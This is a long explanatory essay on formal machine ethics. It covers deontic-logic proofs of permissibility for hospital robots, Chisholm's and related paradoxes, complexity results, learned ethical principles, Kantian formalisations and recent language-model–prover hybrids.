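In 2005 and 2006 Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that a robot should act only if software can prove the act permissible under an ethical code that humans have chosen. The robot should also do whatever the code makes obligatory, except when available actions tie or conflict. If a hospital's code forbade withholding pain medication in some situation, no robot there would withhold it, and the staff could read an explanation of the proof in ordinary English. They preferred proofs to tests because a robot that has passed every test so far may still fail the next one.

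Their method has four parts:

- The code, which ethicists write in English and logicians translate into formulas. It sorts acts into permissible, forbidden and obligatory.
- An "ethics-free" ontology, which supplies words such as "patient" and "medication" and general truths, for instance about the order of moments in time.
- Facts about the place where the robot works, such as the hospital's floor plan.
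- A theorem prover and a model finder, which people can question and whose answers they can use in their own reasoning.

If the software can't determine whether an act is permissible, the robot stops and a team of people decides. The team must be able to follow the proofs, so they have to be in natural deduction, a style close to the way mathematicians argue. Hardly anyone can follow the proofs that many automated provers produce.

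The ethical code is supposed to contain everything normative. The barrier theorems imply that without it, the ontology and the floor plan yield no duty that a robot could fail to perform. Bringsjord and colleagues don't say which code is right. They suggest that a hospital could mix theories, with a utilitarian rule for doses of painkiller and a stricter, duty-based one for mercy killing. They accept that their method is useless if people can't formulate a code, and advise against using robots in life-or-death situations where nobody can state the governing principles in clear English.

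### What a robot ought to see to

Standard deontic logic can express "it ought to be that the patient gets her dose", but this doesn't specify who should give it. An engineer could instead write "it ought to be that the robot gives the dose". John Horty argued in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) that this is still different from saying that the robot ought to give the dose.

Horty's example is a gambler, but a medical case makes the same point. Suppose a robot can give a drug that always relieves half the patient's pain, or an untested one that relieves either all of it or none. In the best possible future, the robot gives the untested drug and it works. If the ideal worlds are the best possible futures, it ought to be that the robot gives the untested drug. But it hardly follows that the robot ought to give it, because the robot can't choose whether the drug works.

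Horty's logic therefore compares acts, not just futures. One act dominates another if its result is at least as good whatever happens outside the agent's control, and better in at least one case. When an agent has finitely many options, it ought to see to it that p if every undominated act guarantees p. Neither drug dominates the other, so the robot has no duty to give the untested one. The comparison requires a value for each possible future, which the model's builder has to supply.

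Bringsjord and colleagues adopt two operators from this logic, "agent a sees to it that p" and "agent a ought to see to it that p". They use the second to formalise part of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics: if a state of affairs p is injurious to a human, every robot ought to see to it that not p. Read strictly, this rule gives every robot a duty to prevent every injury to any human anywhere. The rule also needs a definition of "injurious", which is likely to be as contested as a definition of "harm".

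### Two robots in intensive care

The main example in the 2006 paper is set in a hospital in 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. R1 could end the life support, without human authorisation, to obtain organs for five other people. Robot R2 looks after the patient mentioned earlier, who is in extreme pain and needs a very costly drug. R2 could delay the drug to save money.

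There are four candidate codes:

- J: R1 ought to see to it that life support ends.
- J*: J holds, and R2 ought to see to it that the drug comes late.
- O: R2 ought to see to it that the drug does not come late.
- O*: O holds, and R1 ought to see to it that life support does not end.

J is a harsh kind of utilitarianism and O is closer to common sense. The versions with a star extend each code to the other robot. (The paper's English gloss of J* gives R1 the job of delaying the drug, but the formula gives it to R2, and only the formula affects the proof.)

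Bringsjord and colleagues then label the four possible outcomes. A plus means good, a minus means bad, and exclamation marks make either one stronger.

| | R2 gives the drug on time | R2 delays the drug |
|---|---|---|
| R1 continues life support | +!! | − |
| R1 ends life support | −! | −!! |

They chose symbols over numbers to avoid suggesting that only a utilitarian could use the method.

An obligation doesn't imply that anyone fulfils it, so Bringsjord and colleagues also assume that the robots meet all their "stringent" obligations and that the obligations in the example are stringent. An obligation is stringent if the robot ought to see to it that it has that obligation. With these assumptions, the prover can take each code in turn and look for a proof that the outcome is +!!.

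With O*, there is a proof. O* includes O's rule that R2 ought not to delay the drug, and adds that R1 ought not to end life support. Both robots do as they ought, and the table labels the result +!!. With O alone the proof fails, because nothing stops R1 from ending life support. J and J* both require R1 to end it. Only O* guarantees the best outcome, and Bringsjord and colleagues conclude that their technique will select it.

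Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) repeated the exercise in *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, using standard deontic logic and a different prover, Hyper. They also found that only O* works. Once they had translated the problem into Hyper's format, the proof took about a twentieth of a second. Horty's operator makes no difference to this example, since neither robot has to gamble. They conclude that +!! holds in every ideal world, so the best outcome *ought* to happen, although whether it will still depends on the robots.

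### Swapping the labels

Furbach and colleagues point out that in their version, labels such as "+!!" are propositional letters, which the prover treats like p or q. No axiom connects them to health, pain or anything else that makes an outcome good or bad.

Suppose somebody swaps the best and worst labels, so that +!! now belongs to the outcome in which R1 ends life support and R2 delays the drug. The codes, the robots and the prover stay the same. J* requires R1 to end life support, as J does, and also requires R2 to delay the drug. When both robots do as they ought under J*, the result is now the outcome labelled +!!. J alone does not guarantee this outcome because it leaves R2 free to give the drug on time, and O and O* both require R2 to give it on time.

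| Code | Guarantees +!! with the original labels? | Guarantees +!! after the swap? |
|---|---|---|
| J | No | No |
| O | No | No |
| J* | No | **Yes** |
| O* | **Yes** | No |

So the same search that selected the humane code now selects the code under which one patient dies so that her organs can be used and another is left in agony. The new proof is also valid and has the same steps as the old one.

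This shows that the search can't help someone who is undecided between J* and O* on moral grounds. That person must first decide which outcome is best, and the labels that record the decision are normative axioms, though they look like data. This limit doesn't refute Bringsjord and colleagues, who say that people must choose the code and add that human overseers will "hopefully" have required O* anyway.

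The search is more useful to people who already agree about the outcomes. It would show them that O, which sounds kind, leaves one of the patients unprotected. A hospital could find gaps in a much longer rulebook the same way, by checking its rules against a separate judgement of what they should achieve.

### Learning from ethicists' verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted a program to find the ethical principle on its own. One of their early programs, Jeremy, instead followed Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism, with the normative axiom that only pleasure matters. For each person affected by an act, it multiplied the intensity of the pleasure or displeasure by its duration and its probability. It then added up the results and recommended the act with the highest total.

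The Andersons thought this too simple and turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one. Ross gave no rule for deciding which duty is stronger, so the Andersons looked for one using inductive logic programming, which finds general rules that fit a set of examples.

The Andersons' test case was a patient who refuses a recommended treatment. A health worker can accept this or try again to change the patient's mind. They scored both options from −2 to +2 on three duties: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. This gave 18 possible cases. The Andersons supplied the right answers to four, and the program found a rule that also gave the right answers to the other 14. The rule is to challenge the decision if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or forgo a great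 benefit.

The answers came from a discussion of similar cases by two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and the Andersons assumed that other bioethicists would agree. These verdicts only describe what ethicists judge, so a bridge premise is needed that the machine ought to act as they would. This premise is much better than the one behind Tay, the chatbot that learned from Twitter. The scoring also requires ethical judgment, because someone has to decide that a particular refusal counts as −1 for autonomy and not −2.

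Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020) review this work in *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* and describe two programs that came out of it. MedEthEx advises health workers on such dilemmas. EthEl reminds elderly patients to take their medicine and uses the same rule to decide when a refusal is serious enough to notify an overseer. A doctor enters how much harm a missed dose could do and how soon.

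### Harm as a side effect

Many people think it is sometimes permissible to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. Philosophers call this the doctrine of double effect. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord formalised it in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017), using the deontic cognitive event calculus. This logic has operators for what agents know, believe, intend and ought to do, and a way of describing how events change the world. With Peveler, they note in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (2019) that researchers have also used the calculus to model virtue ethics and *akrasia* (acting against one's better judgement).

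In their version, an act passes if it meets four conditions:

1. It is not forbidden.
2. Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set threshold.
3. The agent intends some good effect and no bad one.
4. No bad effect is a means to a good one.

To test the last condition, the program deletes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the bad effect. If the good effect no longer happens, the bad effect was a means to it.

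They tried this on two trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill two people. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to another track, where it will kill a third person. Switching would still save the two if the program deleted the third person, so the death is a side effect and the act passes. In the second, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing the third person in front of it. The act fails because the two die when the program deletes that person. The program took about four seconds to evaluate both cases.

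These verdicts match what most people say, but they depend on numbers and rules that the researchers put in. They gave each death a value of −1 and everything else 0, and set the threshold at 0.5. If saving two people while one dies is a net gain of 1, a threshold of 1.5 would have ruled out the switch as well. They also gave the agent an obligation to save the two people, though they would have preferred it to derive this obligation from something more basic. They explicitly set aside the question of where the values come from.

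Applying the doctrine also requires knowing what the agent intends. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two driverless cars that both hit a dog to avoid hitting a person, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. Both cars act the same way, but only the car that hasn't learned to like killing dogs complies with the doctrine. Engineers can't verify that a system complies unless they can find out what it intends, and asking the system would mean relying on its honesty.

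Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) applied the doctrine of double effect to firearms in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*. In one simulation an AI locks a gunman's weapon, and in another it lets the police shoot him to save four officers. Each proof took about three seconds or less. They remark that it is hard to say exactly why killing is wrong, but that the reason must be written as a formula before a prover can use it. Their answer is that killing people ends any chance they had of reaching their goals. The main formula they describe forbids preventing another human from achieving their goals unless double effect permits it. That seems too broad, since anyone who wins a game of chess knowingly prevents the opponent from winning.

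### A workbench for moral theories

Each of these projects is tied to a particular logic. Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019) wanted to make the logic easy to change. Their *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* presents LogiKEy, a method for building ethical reasoners in Isabelle and similar tools. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) applies LogiKEy to teaching.

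LogiKEy has three layers: a logic at the bottom, an ethical or legal theory in the middle, and a particular application at the top. Researchers can define each logic's operators inside higher-order logic, so they don't have to write a new prover for each one. For example, they can define "p is permitted in world w" as "p is true in some world that is ideal from the standpoint of w". Isabelle's ordinary tools can then search for proofs and countermodels. If a theory leads to an absurd verdict, its designer can revise the theory or the logic beneath it.

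Benzmüller and colleagues envision a separate checker that assesses the actions a planner suggests before the planner carries them out. The planner could be a neural network, since the checker needs only its suggestions. In one of their examples, a smart home checks whether its handling of personal data complies with European data protection law.

The norms come mainly from the middle layer. As with the ward's rules, "the law forbids this" is a descriptive statement, so the smart home also needs the premise that it ought to obey the law. Choosing a logic for the bottom layer also involves a moral judgment, because it settles whether obligations can conflict, which the case of Orestes showed to be a moral question. The formalisation of Gewirth's argument, one of LogiKEy's case studies, used a logic that allows conflicts.

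### Kant's test as an axiom

Immanuel Kant's ethics looks promising for machines because its central rule doesn't mention any particular act. Under this rule, called the Formula of Universal Law, people may act only on maxims that they could at the same time will everyone to follow. A maxim is a personal principle of the form "I will do this for that purpose".

Thomas Powers considered in 2006 how a machine might use Kant's categorical imperative. The machine would turn each maxim into a universal rule, check it for contradictions with the maxims it had already accepted, and classify the act as forbidden, permissible or obligatory. It would also need common-sense rules that allow exceptions. One difficulty is that the machine needs a reason to reject a new maxim that contradicts an old one. If it always keeps the older maxim, its ethics will depend on the order in which it encountered them.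 Dyoub and colleagues say that these ideas remained abstract and that nobody proposed an implementation.

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) describes a working version in Isabelle. It explicitly adds Kant's formula as an axiom to the logic of conditional obligation that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used for Gewirth. To test the result, it states properties that Kantian ethics ought to have and uses Isabelle to look for proofs or countermodels. The system does better on these tests than two earlier attempts. The tests measure how faithful the system is to Kant, not whether Kant was right, and the paper says it uses Kantian ethics because it is the most natural theory to automate, not because it is the best.

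The most recent attempt is the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, which Olson (2026) presents in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*. Olson accepts that machines need moral axioms, because learning ethics purely from data would mean inferring an "ought" from an "is". But the usual axioms, such as "do not harm", ignore an agent's purposes and need endless exceptions. A surgeon who cuts into a willing patient would break that one. Olson's alternative is a single rule:

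*Acting on a maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows from the background facts, the agent's willing the maxim, and the agent's willing that everyone with the same purpose act on it.*

In the main example, Karli wants money to travel and considers borrowing it from Jan on a false promise to repay. The proof uses three background facts: somebody else also wants money to travel, a promise to repay brings in money only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. Karli has to will a world in which everyone who wants travel money makes false promises. Somebody in that world makes a false promise, so lenders don't believe promises to repay, and false promises bring in no money. But in willing her own maxim, Karli wills that her false promise brings in money. This is a contradiction, so the act is impermissible.

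Olson gives similar proofs against murdering a rival for a job and against never helping anyone. Lying and murder do not appear in any of the axioms, which is an advantage over a list of prohibitions. But some of the background facts are too strong. For example, people still lend money in a world with many false promises, so Olson plans to add words like "most" to the logic.

One of the rules about willing causes a more serious problem. It implies that anyone who wills p also wills q whenever "if p, then q" is true. The proofs apply this to ordinary facts, including the one about lenders. But when p is false, "if p, then not-p" is true in classical logic, so anyone who wills p also wills not-p, which another of Olson's rules forbids. So a maxim is impermissible whenever the facts contradict its universal version. For the surgeon, that version is roughly "everyone who wants to save someone's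 life cuts into them". If the background facts include one nurse who wanted to save a patient and used a drug instead, the logic forbids surgery.

Olson could avoid this by applying the rule only to logical truths. The proof about Karli would then need another way to bring the facts about lenders into the imagined world, and someone would have to decide which facts belong there.

Even a repaired version would depend on moral input. The rule in italics is a bridge premise, because it links permission to the absence of a contradiction. The result also depends on how someone describes the act. Olson points out that murder might pass the test if described in the maxim as "destroying a collection of cells", and accepts that choosing the right description probably still takes moral judgement.

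### How many systems, and how well tested?

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) reviews 49 papers covering 48 systems that had been built or were described in enough detail for someone else to build. The papers came from a search of eight databases and a manual follow-up of related papers. Logic was the most common technique, and only about a tenth of the papers relied purely on machine learning. Nearly three-quarters proposed a general method rather than one for a particular setting, such as a hospital.

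More than half the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked examples. The others were split about equally between tests and formal proofs. Few supplied their code, so other researchers would have struggled to repeat the work. In the same year, Dyoub and colleagues judged none of the existing approaches fully convincing.

Part of the trouble was that the field had no benchmarks. To test an image classifier, researchers can check whether the picture shows a giraffe. Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss three sources of right answers for a moral machine and find problems with all of them. The public once widely accepted slavery, experts in ethics disagree about fundamental questions, and the law doesn't cover most everyday lies. A formal proof doesn't need a list of right answers, but they point out that it assumes a correct and widely accepted specification, which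 is at least as hard to get.

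## Why did the deontic-logic programme stall?

Bringsjord and colleagues set their intensive-care example in 2020, by which time they imagined teams of robots would deliver much of health care. But that year no hospital had robots that acted only when they could prove an action was permissible. The programme stalled for several reasons, some much more important than others. Bringsjord and colleagues had foreseen three: people who break their obligations, slow reasoning, and the lack of an ethical code. Other researchers had trouble connecting formulas to the physical world, and systems that learn from data overtook systems that follow hand-written rules.

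### The surgeon who doesn't operate

Robots will work with people, and people break their obligations. Bringsjord and colleagues use a puzzle that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963 to show why this is a problem for deontic logic. Jones ought to perform lifesaving surgery. If he performs it, he ought to tell the patient that he will. If he doesn't perform it, he ought not to tell the patient that he will. Jones doesn't perform it. This could easily happen in a real hospital, but the four statements imply a contradiction in standard deontic logic.

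| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Os | Premise: he ought to operate. |
| 2 | O(s → t) | Premise: it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient. |
| 3 | not s → O(not t) | Premise: if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell the patient. |
| 4 | not s | Premise: he doesn't operate. |
| 5 | Os → Ot | Line 2 and the axiom O(p → q) → (Op → Oq) |
| 6 | Ot | Lines 1 and 5 |
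| 7 | O(not t) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 8 | not O(not t) | Line 6 and the axiom that obligations never conflict |

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so a robot with lines 1 to 4 in its memory could prove that any act is permissible. Requiring such a proof before the robot acts would fail as a safeguard just when a person had already done something wrong.

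Rewriting the premises removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If line 3 becomes O(not s → not t), it follows from line 1 alone, and so does the opposite advice, O(not s → t). If line 2 becomes s → Ot, it follows from line 4, and so does s → O(not t). In English the four statements seem independent, and Gratzl and Pavlović reject the alternative formalisations because they lose this independence. The problem arises because the semantics only separates ideal worlds from all the others. Jones operates in every ideal world, so those worlds don't determine what he should do if he doesn't operate.

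Forrester's paradox of the gentle murderer is similar. Smith ought not to kill his mother, but if he does kill her, he ought to do it gently. He does kill her, so he ought to kill her gently. Killing her gently entails killing her, and in standard deontic logic whatever an obligation entails is also obligatory, so Smith ought to kill his mother.

Ross's paradox applies the same rule to a case that involves no wrongdoing. If I ought to mail a letter, then I ought to mail it or burn it, and I can satisfy this derived obligation by burning the letter. This seems less serious, because burning the letter still violates the original obligation. But it would matter if an engineer let a robot pick any derived obligation as its goal.

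### What the repairs cost

One repair is to weaken the logic. Gratzl and Pavlović describe a system by Brian Chellas that gives up the axiom used in line 5 and lets obligations conflict. This removes Chisholm's contradiction, but it still follows that Smith ought to kill his mother. An even weaker system also avoids the other two paradoxes because it no longer extends obligations to whatever they entail. But in that system, if a nurse ought to read the chart and wash her hands, it doesn't follow that she ought to read the chart.

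A more popular repair is conditional obligation, as in "q is obligatory, given p". *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) uses a version that ranks worlds from morally best to worst. In this version, "q is obligatory, given p" means that q is true in the best worlds where p is true. In the best worlds where Jones doesn't operate, he doesn't say that he will, so his two conditional duties are consistent.

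The difficulty is knowing when to drop the condition. If q is obligatory given p, then q seems to be obligatory when p is true, and also when p is itself obligatory. Accepting both rules brings the contradiction back, because the first implies that Jones ought not to tell the patient and the second implies that Jones ought to. Carmo and Jones's logic, which Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used for Gewirth's argument, avoids this by using separate operators for what ideally ought to be and what ought to be now that someone has broken a duty. But the logic is hard to use safely. In the Gewirth case, a premise that looked harmless implied that everyone had a right to be without freedom.

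Input/output logic treats a norm as a pair, with a fact as the input and an obligation as the output (Stenseke, 2023, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*). People comply with norms or violate them, but the norms are neither true nor false. This avoids a puzzle called Jørgensen's dilemma. "Love your neighbour as yourself" seems to imply "love your neighbour", yet logicians define valid arguments in terms of truth, and commands don't seem to be true or false.

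Jones would have three norms: he must operate, he must tell if he operates, and he must not tell if he doesn't operate. If he doesn't operate, the third norm forbids telling. But if one norm's output can trigger another, the duty to operate still triggers the duty to tell, and the two conflict. Logicians therefore add a constraint that sets aside any norm the facts already violate, leaving only the duty not to tell.

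The paradoxes probably delayed the programme more than they blocked it. Bringsjord and colleagues knew in 2006 that some deontic logics could handle broken duties, and were working on automating those logics. LogiKEy later made several such logics available in Isabelle. But no single logic replaced the standard one, and Gratzl and Pavlović mention "revenge paradoxes" that arise when logicians try to explain away the original paradoxes.

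### How hard is the reasoning?

The computation needed for some reasoning problems grows so fast with their size that no computer can solve the large ones in a reasonable time. Stenseke compares them to choosing the best salad from a salad bar when the taste depends on the combination of ingredients. Thirty ingredients allow more than a billion salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

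Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the size of the input. Polynomial-time problems are usually manageable. Proposed solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but no known method always finds a solution quickly. PSPACE-complete problems are probably harder still. EXPTIME-complete problems need exponential time in the worst case. If a problem is undecidable, no program can correctly answer every case of it.

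| Logic | Worst-case difficulty of its reasoning problems |
|---|---|
| Ordinary logic of "not", "and" and "or" | NP-complete |
| Basic modal logic, the family that includes standard deontic logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Modal logic for several agents with common knowledge | EXPTIME-complete |
| Dynamic logic, about what programs bring about | EXPTIME-complete |
| A fragment of the agency logic behind "ought to see to it that" | Undecidable |
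| Input/output logic | At least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| A restricted defeasible deontic logic, whose rules allow exceptions | Polynomial time |

The manageable logic in the last row can express very little. It has simple statements, their negations, and obligations and permissions about them, but no way to nest these or to express "all" and "some".

These results are less damaging to the programme than they sound. The agency logic that Bringsjord and colleagues used is decidable. They also estimated that the code, the general truths and the local facts would total at most about four million formulas, which they thought provers could already handle fast enough. Stenseke points out that programmers use dynamic logic to verify software even though it is EXPTIME-complete. The worst cases may be rare in practice, and the demonstrations of machine ethics ran in seconds, though they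 were very small.

Computational complexity also can't explain why researchers moved from logic to learning. Stenseke finds intractable problems in nearly every approach to machine ethics, including calculating consequences and learning from examples, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. A robot that must decide in a fraction of a second will have to use an imperfect method whichever approach its designers choose.

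### Getting the facts into the formulas

A prover can use "the patient is in pain" only after something has put that formula into its memory. Briggs points out in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* that even a perfect ethical reasoner will go wrong if it gets the wrong facts. Briggs imagines a robot whose only rule is not to knock down towers of soda cans that belong to anyone but its operator. The robot refuses an order to knock down such a tower, but it will drive into the tower when told to go forward, unless someone has programmed it to infer what will happen. An operator can also lie about who owns the tower. If the robot responds by distrusting anyone who gives a forbidden order, it becomes useless to people who made an honest mistake.

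*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) found this gap in the systems that researchers had built. One was an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons, designed by Ronald Arkin's group. It collects evidence in logical form and vetoes any proposed attack that breaks the laws of war. But the designers assumed that the weapon could distinguish targets accurately, and their case studies supplied the necessary information in advance. The other systems also interpreted their surroundings in very simple ways or received the facts in advance.

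Predicting consequences is a further problem. Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Lab built robots that simulate the results of possible actions, including where nearby people are likely to walk. Such a robot can step in when someone is heading towards danger. Simulation works well for predicting collisions, but Dennis and Fisher argue that it doesn't work for risks to people's free will, and that it probably doesn't work for risks to privacy within a family.

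Engineers must also choose which features of a situation the robot considers. GenEth, a later program by the Andersons, learns ethical principles from ethicists' verdicts. For one care robot, the features included both "readiness", which is mostly about battery charge, and the more abstract "good". The principle it learned divided the possible comparisons between actions into 13 regions, each with its own verdict, and Dennis and Fisher note that rules this complex leave room for error.

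A mistake in how engineers classify an action can be fatal even if the system's reasoning is flawless. Nallur, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Partially Synthesized Position on the Automation of Machine Ethics*, describe a smart home that follows the doctrine of double effect, which forbids intending any harm. At night the house has to turn on the lights so that the people inside can evacuate. Lights use electricity, so if engineers have classified using electricity as an intended harm, the doctrine forbids turning them on.

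These practical difficulties probably held the programme back more than the paradoxes or the complexity results. Some are also partly normative. A hospital database can show who is a patient, but no sensor can detect harm until somebody decides what counts as harm. Briggs regards the remaining difficulties as long-standing problems of AI in general, so a robot that learned its ethics would face them too. The logicians also had to express every relevant fact in a vocabulary fixed in advance.

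### A logic without a code

The logic is neutral between ethical codes by design, so people have to supply one. Bringsjord and colleagues admit that if people can't, "our logic-based approach is impotent".

Nobody has supplied an ethical code that everyone accepts. In the paper with the smart-home example, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and two co-authors report that the main ethical theories are inconsistent with one another, as far as they can tell from formalising them. They are still looking for a way round this.

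Nallur's example in the same paper is a robot that lets relatives see and talk to an elderly person by video. A caregiver may need to check on her in her bedroom, where she expects privacy, and a duty-based reasoner and a utilitarian one may reach different verdicts. Nallur suggests that the robot should follow whichever principle the people affected prefer in that kind of case. This is another bridge premise, but a care home could adopt it without first deciding which moral theory is correct.

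The lack of an agreed ethical code can't fully explain why the deontic-logic programme stalled. Hospitals already work from rulebooks that philosophers would dispute, and a robot could do the same. Learned systems spread without an agreed code. Developers can train them without writing down a complete code, because norms also enter through the training examples and the choices of the people who rate the systems' answers. By contrast, a theorem prover can't check whether an act is permissible until somebody has written the norms as formulas.

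### Instructions in plain English

Writing norms as formulas is slow. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) cites anecdotal reports that an experienced coder can translate only four or five pages of law a day and risks burning out.

In 2006 there seemed to be no alternative to formal logic. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that machines could not work directly with ordinary language, and would not be able to "for the foreseeable future", so one couldn't just give a robot Asimov's laws and tell it to obey them. People now instruct language models in plain English, and developers who use Constitutional AI write their principles in it too.

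*Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gives the usual case against deontic logic, that it copes badly with large and changing environments and requires people to encode norms by hand. The paper compares five models with human judges on stories about social norms, told in text and in pictures. It also describes robots that would use language models to learn norms and reason about them.

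Language models were probably the decisive change. Earlier obstacles had kept the logical systems small, and language models offered a way to skip the most laborious step. They are still unreliable, however. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that even the best models it tested were inconsistent on basic inferences, such as from "you must" to "you may". Like people's, their answers depended on an argument's content as well as its form. A proof checker never makes this kind of mistake, though newer models may make fewer of them.

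### Has it really stalled?

Not all researchers in the field would say the programme has stalled. In their 2023 position paper, Nallur and three colleagues call the state of the art "unsettled" and say this isn't a bad thing, because people are trying very different ideas. Nallur thinks the field is still in its infancy. All four agree that ethical reasoning good enough for many applications can be formalised and implemented, and they recommend a formal approach for most current systems that make decisions with an ethical impact.

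Bringsjord and Govindarajulu go much further and state as a theorem that artificial moral agents already exist. They define a moral agent as an artificial agent capable of following their method, which starts with choosing an ethical theory and ends with installing it in a machine. Since they have built such agents, the theorem follows. Dennis and Nallur accept the derivation but doubt that the definition captures what people mean by a moral agent. The dispute is the same as the one over the engineer who defined "Good" as keeping a drug below a certain level.

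The two also argue that machine learning alone can't produce machine ethics, because ethical principles are statements and have to be applied to circumstances that don't appear in past data. This argument seems hasty, because language models learn from text full of ethical principles and can apply a principle that a user has just stated to a case nobody has described before. Experiments are needed to determine whether they apply it correctly.

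Research on deontic logic has continued, but the plan to have robots in ordinary use act only on proofs of permissibility seems to have stalled. The main example in 2006 was an imaginary hospital, and the main example in 2023 was still imaginary. It was a freight yard run by a future company, where a robot diverts a runaway train away from five other robots and towards one.

### Language models with provers

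Researchers have recently combined the two approaches, using a language model to write the formulas and a logical system to reason with them. Horner and colleagues had models translate part of an Australian consumer code for telephone companies into defeasible deontic logic. The models correctly labelled every item as an obligation, a permission or a prohibition, but matching whole rules was harder. One of the best versions produced 45 rules, 36 of which had the same meaning as one of the 52 rules written by experts. Some of the others were reasonable readings that the experts had left out.

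But the experts' version is only one interpretation. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same parts of Australian copyright law into rules. About 3 per cent of their rules agreed in meaning. After the coders settled on a shared vocabulary, agreement rose to between 26 and 53 per cent.

Farjami and colleagues gave a model premises, a moral verdict and an explanation of the verdict. The model translated all three into formulas, and Isabelle tried to prove the verdict from the premises and the explanation. If the proof failed, the model received the failed step and revised the explanation, up to three times. The researchers tested this on 103 cases, 47 of them from bioethics and similar fields. The table shows how often this produced a valid proof.

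| Logic | With DeepSeek | With GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First-order logic, with no built-in "ought" | 43% | 40% |
| Standard deontic logic | 77% | 78% |
| Conditional obligation with ranked worlds | 60% | 51% |
| Carmo and Jones's logic | 61% | 75% |

Standard deontic logic did best, despite Chisholm's paradox. One reason may be that the models wrote malformed formulas more often in the two conditional logics. Both models are old, so newer ones might well change the ranking.

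In one case, a patient severely confused by a high fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises are that one should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good, and the verdict is that one ought to treat the patient. The first proof failed because nothing connected the premises to the verdict. With Carmo and Jones's logic, the model then added that the duty to promote wellbeing takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous, which led to a valid proof.

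The added statement is a plausible bridge premise, but the model supplied it because the proof needed it to reach a verdict that was fixed from the start. Given the opposite verdict, the model might have added that a refusal counts whatever state the patient is in. Farjami and colleagues say they make no moral claim about how to judge the cases. Their percentages measure how often an explanation became a valid proof, not how often the verdict was right.

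### What language models leave undone

Language models greatly reduce the work of encoding norms and let people state them in English. They can also supply facts by describing camera images, though a proof that relies on such a description is only as reliable as the description. Joining a model to a prover catches invalid inferences, but it doesn't stop an operator from lying or make the consequences of an act easy to predict.

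Someone still has to choose the norms, and the hybrids make this easier to overlook. In the 2006 design, all the norms were supposed to be in a code that people had chosen. A model that repairs failed proofs can add a norm that nobody at the hospital has read. The hospital could allow the model to add only factual premises, but then someone would have to work out which premises are factual. In the fever case, with the ranked-worlds logic, the model added the premise that a non-autonomous refusal is not a valid reason to withhold treatment. Farjami and colleagues list this as a descriptive refinement, but it is at least partly normative, because two doctors could agree on every fact about the patient's fever and confusion and still disagree about the premise.

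## What do current safety theorems assume about good and bad?

In the fever case, a normative premise slipped into the proof as a factual detail. To find such premises in a safety theorem, a reader can ask three questions:

1. Which symbols carry value? These are the ones that would make a reader approve or disapprove of the system, such as "safe", "utility" or "catastrophic".
2. Does the theorem define these symbols, assume something about them, or leave them as parameters, which are blanks for the user to fill in?
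3. Does the theorem survive if the symbols get the opposite meaning?

The third question generalises the intensive-care example, in which swapping the labels made the same search select the code that sacrifices a patient. A theorem that still holds after the swap applies to both good and bad systems, so something else has to show that a particular system is good.

### Programs that don't crash

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's AI model, Claude, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (code that many other programs reuse), in collaboration with a partner, Theorem. The work built on fuzz tests, which run a library on many varied inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, but the proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic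 Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the compiled test programs exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This guarantee holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux.

Software converted each library's existing fuzz tests into formal specifications, so people did not have to write new ones. The proofs run to about 180 million lines in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

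Hardly any symbol in these proofs expresses a value judgment. The model of the processor defines memory errors but does not classify them as bad, so someone who thought crashes were good could accept every line of the proof and still regret the conclusion. Readers supply the norm that memory errors are bad, which is easy to accept because attackers use them to take over computers. But a library that never crashes works equally well in a hospital's records system and in a blackmailer's spyware.

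Assertions are a partial exception. An assertion is a condition that a programmer expects to hold at some point in a program, and the program stops if the condition is false. A programmer could assert that a dose stays below 10 milligrams, and a proof that no assertion fails would also show that the program keeps to the limit the programmer chose.

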